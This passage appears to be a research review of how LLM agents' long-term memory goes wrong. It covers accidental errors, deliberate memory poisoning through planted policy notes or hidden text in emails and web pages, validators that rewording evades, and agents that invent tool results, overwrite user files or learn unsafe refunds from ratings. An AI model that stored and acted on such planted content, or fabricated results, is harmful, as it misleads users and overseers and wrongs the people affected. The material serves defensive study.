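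*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways text gets into an agent's long-term memory. Someone can tell the agent to remember something, or the developer's prompt can tell it to save whatever seems important. The agent can also summarise a long history when it runs out of room, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what to store. Dash and colleagues write that there is typically no check on that decision before the text is stored.

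### How one false note becomes two

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a blurred scan and takes Northgate Paper's account number to end in 4417 instead of 4471.

1. **Write.** The agent saves a note with the wrong number and prepares the payment. The bookkeeper spots the mistake and corrects the payment by hand, but nobody corrects the note.
2. **Retrieval.** A month later, Northgate asks for payment "to the usual account". The agent searches its memory for the supplier and finds the note.
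3. **Reuse.** The note seems to make the ledger lookup unnecessary, so the agent skips it and pays the account ending in 4417, which belongs to somebody else. The bank confirms the payment.
4. **Second write.** The agent saves a new note: "Northgate Paper, account ending 4417, invoice 2304 paid."

The memory now holds two notes with the same number, one of them backed by a bank confirmation. The agent wrote the second note only because it relied on the first, and the confirmation proves only that money moved. When the agent finds both notes in the third month, they will look like independent evidence for the number.

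### What agents copy from their own past work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored completed tasks as examples for later ones. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network traffic by type of attack. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini in most of the experiments. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but the agent can copy a wrong one just as closely.

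The researchers compared four rules for deciding which completed tasks to store. The table gives each agent's success rate.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

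Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors in memory were responsible by giving the driving agent the same retrieved examples with correct paths in place of the stored ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything or relied on a model to judge what to store, the gap between its performance with stored paths and with correct ones widened as the tasks went on, as one would expect if the agent copied an error, stored the copy and later copied that. With the strictest storage rule, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

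Deleting bad examples also helped, provided the system could recognise them. Under one rule, the system deleted an example after several uses if the tasks it had guided went badly on average. When the system scored those tasks against correct answers, the hospital agent's success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model did the scoring, the network agent's success rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because inaccurate scores can lead the system to delete good examples.

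For the strict rule, the researchers used the known answers to simulate a careful human reviewer. A company using an agent wouldn't already have the right answer to every task, so the model-judged results are probably closer to what an unsupervised agent would achieve.

### When stored lessons make an agent worse

Even lessons from successful work can make an agent perform worse. In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) gave a software-repair agent lessons that a model had drawn from 236 successful runs. The agent solved 19 of 45 test tasks (42%) without memory and 14 (31%) with the lessons. When it also received a similar past solution, where one existed, it solved 18 (40%), one fewer than without memory.

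In one failed run, a stored lesson about web addresses contained the word "clean". The agent inspected a function named clean instead of the faulty function, which it had also found. After the researchers removed the lesson, the agent solved the task. In another run, the agent failed to search for a name written in capitals, but solved the task after the researchers added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA" to its memory. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so a successful retry doesn't prove that the change to memory caused the success. But the examples make it plausible that even a true lesson can distract an agent.

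Lessons can also deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated updates caused the decline, not the solutions.

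On a larger set of 33 puzzles, with ten repetitions, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5%. The researchers then restricted what the model could do during an update:

| How the agent kept its experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| The model could only add lessons | 50.0% |
| The model could only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The agent kept the original records and no lessons | 76.6% |

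The rise from 50.0% to 70.0% suggests that early errors influence later lessons even when the model can't edit the old ones. But original records keep growing and eventually won't fit in the prompt.

Newer models had the same problem to different degrees. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% with it and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then dropped to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory. Seven memory systems, including Mem0, which AutoGPT lists among its integrations, each declined from their peak in at least one test. The tests concerned lessons about how to do a task, and memory of facts such as account numbers may decline less.

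Memory causes only some of the failures that occur while an agent is using it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judging model traced 52% of these failures to a stored entry that the agent had followed. The entry itself was wrong in 20% of all the cases. The rest of the 52% included cases where the agent misused a sound entry or applied it to the wrong situation.

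The judge found no link to memory in the other 48%. Agents also fail by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it usually solved. In the same tests, a memory of simple lessons raised the average score from 79.5 to 87.0, so developers have good reason to keep using memory despite its problems.

### When success teaches the wrong lesson

An agent can also go wrong by storing something true. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that recorded its actions and the ratings they received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in its logs that it had recently received a high rating for refunding an unreasonable request, and had come to associate refunds with high ratings.

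This was a single example with a small test, but it shows a limit of checking memory for accuracy. The refund did earn a high rating, so the entry would pass the check. The agent's mistake was to treat the rating as its only goal, when the company also cares about its money.

In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues tested seven models in 40 situations across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave these to the models as memory. On average, the models took unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. The researchers designed the histories to be tempting, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

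In another test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had stored any strategies, but only 54.4% after it had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and reduced unsafe actions in the tempting situations to 51.4%, but the agent was still much less safe than it had been without memory.

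### One false policy note in a benefits office

Memory poisoning means deliberately planting a false or harmful entry in an agent's memory. In the experiments accompanying their audit, Hossain and colleagues used LangChain to build an agent for a simulated benefits office. The agent had to approve applicants who earned less than $40,000 and lived in a household of more than two people, and deny everyone else. The applicants came from five regions, and each run had 40 claims.

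At the 11th claim, the researchers wrote a fake policy note into the agent's memory to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000. From then on, the agent denied every eligible applicant the note targeted. This happened in all three runs with Qwen-2.5 3B, a small model, and in one run each with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Hossain and colleagues then tried a stricter eligibility rule with two other models and 80 claims per run. The rule's five conditions were an income below $38,000, at least three people in the household, a child under 18, no benefits in the past year and at least two years' residence. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The researchers added the validator to check memory writes.

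| Model | Eligibility rule | No attack | False note | False note with validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B (mean of three runs) | Two conditions | 0.908 | 0.558 | 0.967 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two conditions | 1.000 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Two conditions | 1.000 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five conditions | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five conditions | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

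The attack's perfect success rate is based on few decisions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the drop from 1.000 to 0.875 is five wrong decisions out of 40. Qwen, the small model, made 14 additional errors per run on average, more than Region B alone is likely to account for, so the note probably confused it about other applicants too. Its results also varied a good deal. One run scored 0.750 without an attack but 0.925 with the note and the validator, although the validator should only have kept the memory clean. This noise doesn't account for the main result, since the targeted decisions went wrong with every model.

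Under the five-condition rule, the attack was harder to spot. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 0.925 to 0.900, but the share of eligible Region B applicants it denied rose from 0.250 to 0.875. The published rates would fit a sample with eight such applicants, of whom the agent denied two before the attack and seven after. Five more wrong denials among 80 claims should have lowered accuracy by about six points, so the model probably made about three fewer errors elsewhere by chance. An office that monitored only overall accuracy could miss the attack, and would have a better chance of noticing it by comparing denial rates across regions.

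Hossain and colleagues estimate that such an attack could cause about 8,900 wrongful denials a month in an office with 50,000 applications. They assume that the attack targets a fifth of the applicants, and they use the smallest model's denial rate (0.889).

The type of memory also affects how far the result applies. The agent used a LangChain component that copies the conversation so far into each prompt, so the model saw the false note with every later claim. The researchers also wrote the note into memory themselves. An outsider would first have to get the agent to save the note, and an agent that searches its memory would then have to retrieve it.

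### The validator and the tool gate

The validator runs just before the framework saves an entry. Each write carries a label for its source, which can be the agent, something external or unknown. The check has three steps:

1. If the source is external, it rejects text that matches a list of phrases for overriding policy.
2. If the source is external, it also rejects input that isn't valid JSON, a standard data format.
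3. Whatever the source, it rejects text that matches patterns for denying benefits to a particular group.

The validator accepts everything else. It makes no calls to a model and took an average of 0.016 milliseconds per write in the main experiment. With four of the five models, it prevented all the wrong decisions the note had caused. With the fifth, GPT-4o-mini, about one in six targeted decisions still differed from the run without an attack, though this model also made mistakes when it wasn't attacked.

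These results are less impressive than they look because the patterns match the kind of attack the researchers tried. They concede that an attacker could get past the patterns by rewording the note. A check based on the note's meaning would be harder to evade, but it would need another model, which would be slower and could make its own mistakes. Their proof sketch doesn't help here because it assumes a validator that misses nothing.

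The source label also lets some of the agent's own errors through. When the invoice agent misreads a scan and writes a note about Northgate Paper, the validator skips the first two steps because the source is the agent. The note then passes the third step because it doesn't mention any group of people. The validator also drops rejected writes silently. If it rejected a genuine change of policy, the office might not find out until the agent had decided many claims under the old rules.

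Hossain and colleagues tested a separate gate on tool calls that blocks tools that aren't on an approved list, calls above a rate limit, and file access outside set folders. Of the 100 malicious requests in the test, 50 tried to read files outside the permitted folder, 25 tried to contact unauthorised services and 25 tried to change protected files. The gate stopped all 100 requests, every one of which succeeded without it. It added 0.129 milliseconds per call.

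The gate's result is easier to trust than the validator's because the gate doesn't have to recognise an attack. It blocks an unlisted tool however the attacker words the request. But it checks only the tool's name, the file paths and the rate limit, so it would let an approved payment tool send money to the account given in a false note. The researchers also acknowledge that neither safeguard deals with steps that look harmless individually but do damage together.

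### How an outsider gets a note into memory

Dash and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get false or malicious text into an agent's memory without access to that memory. They hid the text in material the agent had to read, such as emails, files and web pages, and then checked whether the agent had stored it. In a new session, they asked a related question to see whether the stored entry affected the agent's behaviour. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model and default settings for both.

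OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34.3% of cases on average and Hermes in 66.7%. Once stored, it influenced the later session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them.

The difference was greatest for plausible false facts that contained no command, such as a fake company procedure for logging in to the wireless network. The chance that such a fact gets into memory and then affects a later session is:

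chance of storage × chance of influence once stored

This is about 0.5% for OpenClaw (0.083 × 0.059) and about 27% for Hermes (0.645 × 0.421). These rates may differ from those in real use, because they come from a single model and some tests placed the false text directly in the prompt with a warning label.

PromptArmor, the best of the four prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested, detected 84.4% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. A fake notice that a supplier has changed its bank account would be hard for such a filter to catch, since genuine suppliers send similar notices.

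Correct memories can protect an agent from false ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attack in which an ordinary user of a hospital-records agent planted an instruction in its memory to look up the wrong patient. With an empty memory and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the rate fell to about 7%. The agent retrieved only three entries at a time, so the correct ones often displaced the false one.

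The experiment involved only one pair of patients, but it suggests that a supplier with a long payment history would be harder to impersonate than a new one. Frameworks like CrewAI can weaken this protection because they may delete older entries that a newer one contradicts.

### Storing less and recording the source

The simplest remedy for the Northgate error is to keep account numbers out of memory. The company has a ledger, so the agent can look up the number each time and use its memory for things the ledger doesn't contain. Dash and colleagues also recommend precise rules about what an agent may store, instead of a general instruction to save anything important.

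They recommend recording the provenance of any information that has to go into memory, meaning where it came from. If a note is marked "from a scanned invoice, not checked against the ledger", both the agent and any payment rule can treat it with caution. The framework has to record the source when it saves the note, because it may not be possible to work out the source from the text later.

Lee and colleagues tested a version of this idea called WikiTrace, which links every lesson to the record of the run it came from. The prompt tells the agent to consult that record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task. WikiTrace raised the average score to 90.2, from 87.0 with the same lessons without links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent still decides when to consult the records,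 and in three simulated text environments it did so in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The experiment didn't include attackers.

Some systems cryptographically sign each memory entry, which makes its source harder to forge. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry. A hijacked plugin could sign a false entry, and the invoice agent's misread account number would also have a valid signature. *MemLineage* (2026) combines signed trust labels with a record of which older memories the agent used to derive each new one. In the Northgate example, this record could show that the second note depends on the first.

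### Expiry, agreement and rollback

Sunil and colleagues also gave each memory entry a trust score that declined over time, and ignored entries below a threshold. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one could block every entry and a lenient one let subtle attacks through. Age is also a poor guide to whether an account number is correct. Northgate's real number would lose trust over time even if it stayed correct for ten years, while a forged one would have its highest score on the day it arrived.

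Xiong and colleagues tried deleting examples that the agent had rarely or never retrieved during a set period. This greatly shrank the memory and usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. This method would not remove the false Northgate note, because the agent retrieves that note every month.

A-MemGuard, a defence that several of these studies discuss, checks whether memories agree with one another. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the model reasons from each retrieved memory separately, and the system discards those that lead to an unusual line of reasoning. The method works best with several independent memories of similar tasks. When the agent retrieves only one record, there is nothing to compare, and the adaptation tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the method as unsuitable for memories of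 plain facts, since these don't contain comparable lines of reasoning.

An attacker can also plant many similar entries until they become the majority. The invoice agent does this by accident when it saves a second note based on its first mistaken one, because a correct note would then be outnumbered.

*SMSR* (2026) nevertheless reports good results for a simplified agreement check, which let 3.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 8.0% for the paper's own defence. The check compared the model's answers with and without memory and used the one without memory if they differed. The test questions were about a fictional company's internal policies, which the model could not have known, so the check flagged every false answer. It would presumably also flag correct answers that came from memory, so an invoice agent with this safeguard could never use a stored account number.

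No defence is likely to stop every false entry. *MemPoison*, a 2026 benchmark, planted false memories in ten agents that had no defence, and between 55% and 67% of the agents' responses shifted towards the attacker's target. With a defence that sanitised the memory, 27% still did. Developers therefore also need a way to repair a memory after an attack or mistake.

*MemAudit* (2026) proposes a method for finding which stored memories caused a harmful action, so that someone can remove them. In the Northgate example, deleting the first note is not enough, because the second contains the same wrong number. The company would have to find every note and summary that the agent derived from the first, which is difficult unless the framework recorded those connections. It could instead restore a copy of the memory from before the misread scan, but it would lose every correct note saved since then.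 Either way, it would still have to recover the money from the owner of the account ending in 4417.

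## Is the framework at fault, or the model?

When the invoice agent pays the wrong account because of a false note in its memory, the company could blame the model for trusting the note or the framework for storing it unchecked. The argument for blaming the framework has three premises:

1. Frameworks add little to a model's reasoning, so developers who keep refining roles, plans and prompts are working on the wrong part.
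2. Failures arise at handovers that the framework's code could check.
3. Better models do not remove these failures.

The argument needs all three. If better models removed the failures, for example, a company could simply wait for the next model.

### Twenty-two frameworks with the same model

Rasheed and colleagues selected 22 frameworks from 1,200 GitHub repositories and ran them all with GPT-5.2. They built the same pair of agents on each framework, one to answer a question and one to check the answer. The questions came from three standard tests: BBH (27 kinds of reasoning problem), GSM8K (school maths problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

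Thirteen frameworks had average scores within 1.4 points of each other, from 74.57% to 75.94%. (The paper's text gives the number as twelve, but its table lists thirteen.) AutoGPT was one of them, at 75.31%. CrewAI averaged 71.08%, mainly because it scored 79% on BBH, where the others scored about 90%.

Several frameworks did far worse, and Rasheed and colleagues trace the most dramatic failures to the way the frameworks ran the loop:

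- **Camel** kept building prompts that were too long and then shortening them. It ran for 11 days on BBH without finishing, and the researchers stopped it.
- **AutoGen and Mastra** let their agents go on exchanging messages until the researchers' usage quota ran out. AutoGen scored 90.94% on ARC but 4.55% on GSM8K.
- **Upsonic** called the model again whenever it couldn't extract an answer in the expected format, and each new prompt also contained the earlier prompts and outputs.

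A framework could cap prompt length, messages and retries without judging whether any answer is right, so these cases support the second premise.

The paper also reports that Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day for 4.78 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. That would be about $300 per million tokens, while most of the paper's other runs cost about $1.80 per million. The token count may be too low by a factor of a thousand, since 4.78 billion tokens would cost $0.30 per million, close to the average implied by the study's totals. Either way, the $1,434 is not a reliable guide to what such a failure would cost someone else.

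### What the comparison leaves open

The study shows that many frameworks perform about equally well on these questions, but not how much any of them adds to the model, because the results table has no row for GPT-5.2 without a framework. The questions also require little from a framework. An agent can answer a science question without a ledger, a payment tool or last month's notes, and a wrong answer has no effect outside the test.

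All thirteen frameworks in the leading group scored between 44.2% and 44.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores this low and this uniform may come from something the runs shared, such as the scoring or the limit of 1,200 tokens per answer. Rasheed and colleagues instead conclude that frameworks inherit the model's weakness in mathematics, but they also report that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A model that can do that should not fail more than half of GSM8K. MetaGPT scored exactly 0% on GSM8K and 91.6% on ARC, which also looks more like a problem with how the answers were read than with arithmetic.

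Poor scores can also reflect how well the researchers connected a framework to the benchmark. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a comparison in which one framework scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Rasheed and colleagues analyse the failures of Camel, AutoGen, Mastra and Upsonic in detail, but not those of TaskWeaver, which averaged 13.5%, so its low score could be due to the framework or to how they set it up.

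### Changing the framework and keeping the model

Liu and Han used tasks that require action: repairing faults in real software. They ran seven models in three frameworks for coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs unchanged to see how much the scores vary by chance. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models solved, with commas separating the results of repeated runs.

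| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of framework. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode on the first run, but on the second run each of the three frameworks solved 24. Across the models, switching frameworks typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did running the same framework again.

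The result for mini-SWE-agent is good evidence that elaborate frameworks add little to this kind of work. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, for running commands, and cannot shorten a long history. Yet on a larger set of tasks, its average score over four models was within 0.2 points of Claude Code's. Liu and Han also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one framework, tested with the same model, brought no significant gain while token use nearly doubled.

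There were exceptions. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two frameworks by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han link this to answers cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found much larger differences. They crossed four frameworks with four models on six benchmarks and ran every task four times. One benchmark, ClawMark, has workflows that last several days and involve changing data and images. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the three models that could handle images.

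| Model | OpenCode | DeepAgents | Codex CLI | Pi CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 69.6 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 62.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 63.6 | 52.7 | 61.2 | 52.6 |

Kimi K2.7 had the best score in the table with OpenCode but almost the worst with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex CLI worked well with the other two models, so the low score comes from the combination of Kimi and Codex CLI rather than from either one alone.

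The failure also didn't show up as crashes. With Codex CLI, all 400 of Kimi's runs ended normally and delivered a result that the benchmark could score, compared with only 88% with OpenCode. A company that monitored its agents only for crashes would therefore have preferred Codex CLI, even though Kimi scored 12 with it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take, but its response contained neither a tool request nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of the runs with Pi CLI and 6.75% of those with Codex CLI. But the runs without this problem scored almost as badly, so the main cause is still unknown.

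On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with very long inputs, MiniMax M3 scored 87 with Codex CLI and between 13 and 24 with the other frameworks. All four models scored highest with Codex CLI. The first premise is therefore too broad. Frameworks seem to add little when a capable model's input contains everything it needs, but a lot when the framework has to select that input.

### How much of the variation belongs to each

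*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares models and frameworks on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each task for every pairing. The model accounted for 58% of the variation between runs, the framework for 12%, particular combinations of the two for another 12%, and chance for 18%. The framework mattered most on memory tasks, where its effect was larger than the model's among the three main models.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three frameworks on 642 coding tasks and attributes 2.7% of the variation in results to the model and 0.3% to the framework. Both shares are small because the analysis also includes task difficulty, which accounts for 32%. The model's share is nine times the framework's here and about five times in the medical tests.

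*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) takes the opposite view. It cites results showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks with SWE-Agent, a framework for software repair, and 34% with a general-purpose framework. The figures for GPT-5 were 46% and 12%. These gaps are larger than the differences between models within either framework. But the gaps partly reflect the advantage of a specialised tool over a general one, and the paper concedes that public comparisons do not show which component causes the difference.

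These shares depend on which models and frameworks the researchers pick. Comparing three models of similar strength will make the choice of model look unimportant, and the same applies to frameworks. Neither Liu and Han nor Zhang and colleagues tested AutoGPT or CrewAI.

### What users report as bugs

Bug reports, some of them about CrewAI, give a closer view of the handovers. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed 32,373 reports about Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI to 3,037 that could involve a model call and had drawn enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers then searched these for bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the framework handles the response badly.

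They found that 255 of the 3,037 reported bugs, or 8.4%, depended on a particular response from the model, including 36 in CrewAI. The other 2,782 did not, so most of what users reported was closer to ordinary software trouble, such as a failed network connection. Better testing can fix such problems where a better model would not. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes a program that writes tests for framework code and found 88 previously unknown bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

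The 8.4% is based on reported bugs, so it doesn't measure the share of all agent failures that come from the interaction of model and framework. People seldom complain to CrewAI about a model's poor judgment, and they can't report an error they never noticed. Even so, silent errors were the largest group among the 255 bugs, with 108 cases. The other bugs were 71 crashes, 34 cases in which the user received a raw error message, 33 retry loops and 9 runs that hung.

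The framework often determined what kind of failure the user saw. When a model called a tool with a missing or malformed value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model to try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. In CrewAI, the user usually received the raw error. In one report, the model tried to ask another agent a question without naming the agent. CrewAI passed an empty value to the tool, and the user received a message about a "NoneType" object. Checking for the name before running the tool would have caught the mistake.

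### Who repairs what

Chen and colleagues also recorded how developers responded. The table covers five of the eight model behaviours that triggered the bugs. The last two columns leave out cases where the developers did not answer or did not decide where the fix belonged.

| What the model did | Reports | Developers changed the framework | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 |
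| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Broke the expected message format | 49 | 18 | 5 |
| Claimed something that had not happened | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Used a tool or field name that did not exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Developers mostly fixed the framework when code could detect the problem from the response's form, such as an unknown tool name. They were more inclined to blame the model when the response was well-formed but wrong. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, and the user suggested that it check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

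OpenAI and Google can answer this way because they make both the model and the framework. CrewAI runs on other companies' models and cannot retrain them. Users have their own bias because they can propose a change to open-source code but not to a model. This may be one reason 168 of the 255 reports asked for or contained a change to the framework.

Even when developers blame the model, the framework may be able to prevent the failure. The 20 false claims include the case of the CrewAI agent that invented its tool results, and a contributor proposed fixing that bug with a nine-line change to the parser. Across all 255 bugs, developers changed the framework in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. They discussed another 116 without committing to either, and did not respond to the remaining 38. The evidence for the second premise is therefore good for malformed requests and runaway loops, but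 weaker for ignored instructions.

### Do better models remove the failures?

The case for waiting for better models is strong on ordinary tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding framework went from solving 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The gap between frameworks also shrank. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with the older model, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer frameworks and mixes two models, so the gap may have shrunk less than it appears.

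Stronger models also handle the handovers better. METR's newer agent was better at changing course after a mistake. Invented tool results were common with some models and absent with others. A company whose agent skips tool calls may solve the problem quickly by switching models.

But a stronger model isn't always less sensitive to its framework. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks at the first attempt in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1's results differed by less than one point across frameworks. Companies may train a model to work with their own framework. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one framework's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

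Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared gains in accuracy with gains in reliability. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall score averages three qualities: whether repeated runs turn out alike, whether the agent copes with faults and rephrased requests, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. They measure the consistency of outcomes as:

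consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure helps a bookkeeper decide which invoices to check by hand, because predictable failures are easier to guard against.

It can also make progress look like decline. If an old agent always failed at a task and a new one succeeds in 80% of runs, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the new agent is better. The small gain in reliability therefore does not mean that newer agents make nearly as many mistakes as older ones.

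*Claw-Eval* (2026) tests more directly how agents handle faulty tools. In its simulated services, each tool call had a fixed chance, up to 60%, of returning an error or being delayed. With these faults, agents still completed most of the tasks they had managed without them in at least one of three attempts, but the share they completed in all three fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, completing 56.5% of tasks in all three attempts at the highest fault rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo, but its score fell by nearly twice as much.

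All of these faults were either visible or merely slow. A false entry in memory gives even a good model less information with which to detect the error. The planted policy note in the benefits office misled every model tested. The models were supposed to follow policies, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was fake. The third premise holds for failures like this, where the model lacks the information to detect the error, but not for skipped tools or clumsy recovery.

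### Why the blame has no fixed shares

The invoice shows why studies can disagree about the cause even when their measurements are sound. Suppose a share f of invoices carries a false account number. The model fails to notice with probability m, and the framework's checks fail to stop the payment with probability g. If the two miss independently, the share of invoices that the agent pays to the wrong account is:

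f × m × g

With invented figures of 1% for f and 40% for m, an agent in a framework without any check (g = 1) wrongly pays 4 in 1,000 invoices. A better model that misses only 10% of the false numbers reduces this to 1 in 1,000. Keeping the old model but adding a ledger rule that misses 10% reduces it to 0.4 in 1,000. Each wrong payment requires both the model and the framework to miss the false number, so it makes no sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

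If a researcher compared several frameworks that all lacked the ledger rule, g would be 1 in every run. Any difference in wrong payments would come from the model, so the analysis would give the framework a share of zero, even though adding the rule would help more than switching to the better model. The studies that divide up the variation measure how much today's frameworks differ, so they cannot measure the effect of a check that none of those frameworks contains. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed and add the check, as Hossain and colleagues did with their tool gate.

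The framework can do little when nobody can write a rule that detects a wrong answer, as when the bookkeeper asks the agent to judge whether a supplier's complaint is fair. In the formula, g then stays close to 1 whatever the framework does, and only a better model or a person who reads the complaint can reduce the errors.

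## Can agents check their own work or one another's?

When there is no fixed rule for checking an answer, a developer can ask a language model to judge it. AutoGPT's self-critique worked this way in 2023, and CrewAI's manager agents and plain-language guardrails work this way now. A developer can also add an agent to review the others.

Having agents check their own or one another's work is reasonable because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. A bookkeeper can see that 18,400 euros is a lot for an order of paper without knowing how the agent arrived at the figure. A reviewing agent is also easy to set up, since it needs only a role, a few sentences of instructions and another call to the model.

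### What a reviewer shares with the agent it reviews

Suppose the company adds a reviewer to its invoice crew. The reader again misreads Northgate Paper's account number on the blurred scan, and the payments officer prepares a payment to the wrong account. The reviewer compares the reader's summary with the prepared payment and approves the payment because the two match.

The reviewer was right given the text it had. Showing it the scan might not help, because it often runs on the same model as the reader and may misread the same blur. The two agents may also share a false premise. If a forged invoice includes a notice that Northgate has changed banks, both may accept the new account as real, and the reviewer will check only that the payment matches it.

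*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two problems that can arise among agents. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

Extra reviewers help much less when they tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss one error in five would together miss only one in 25 if their misses were independent. If the second always misses what the first misses, together they still miss one in five, despite doing twice as much reviewing.

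### Repairs have to outnumber breakages

A reviewer can also do harm by "correcting" work that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a condition for a check to help:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

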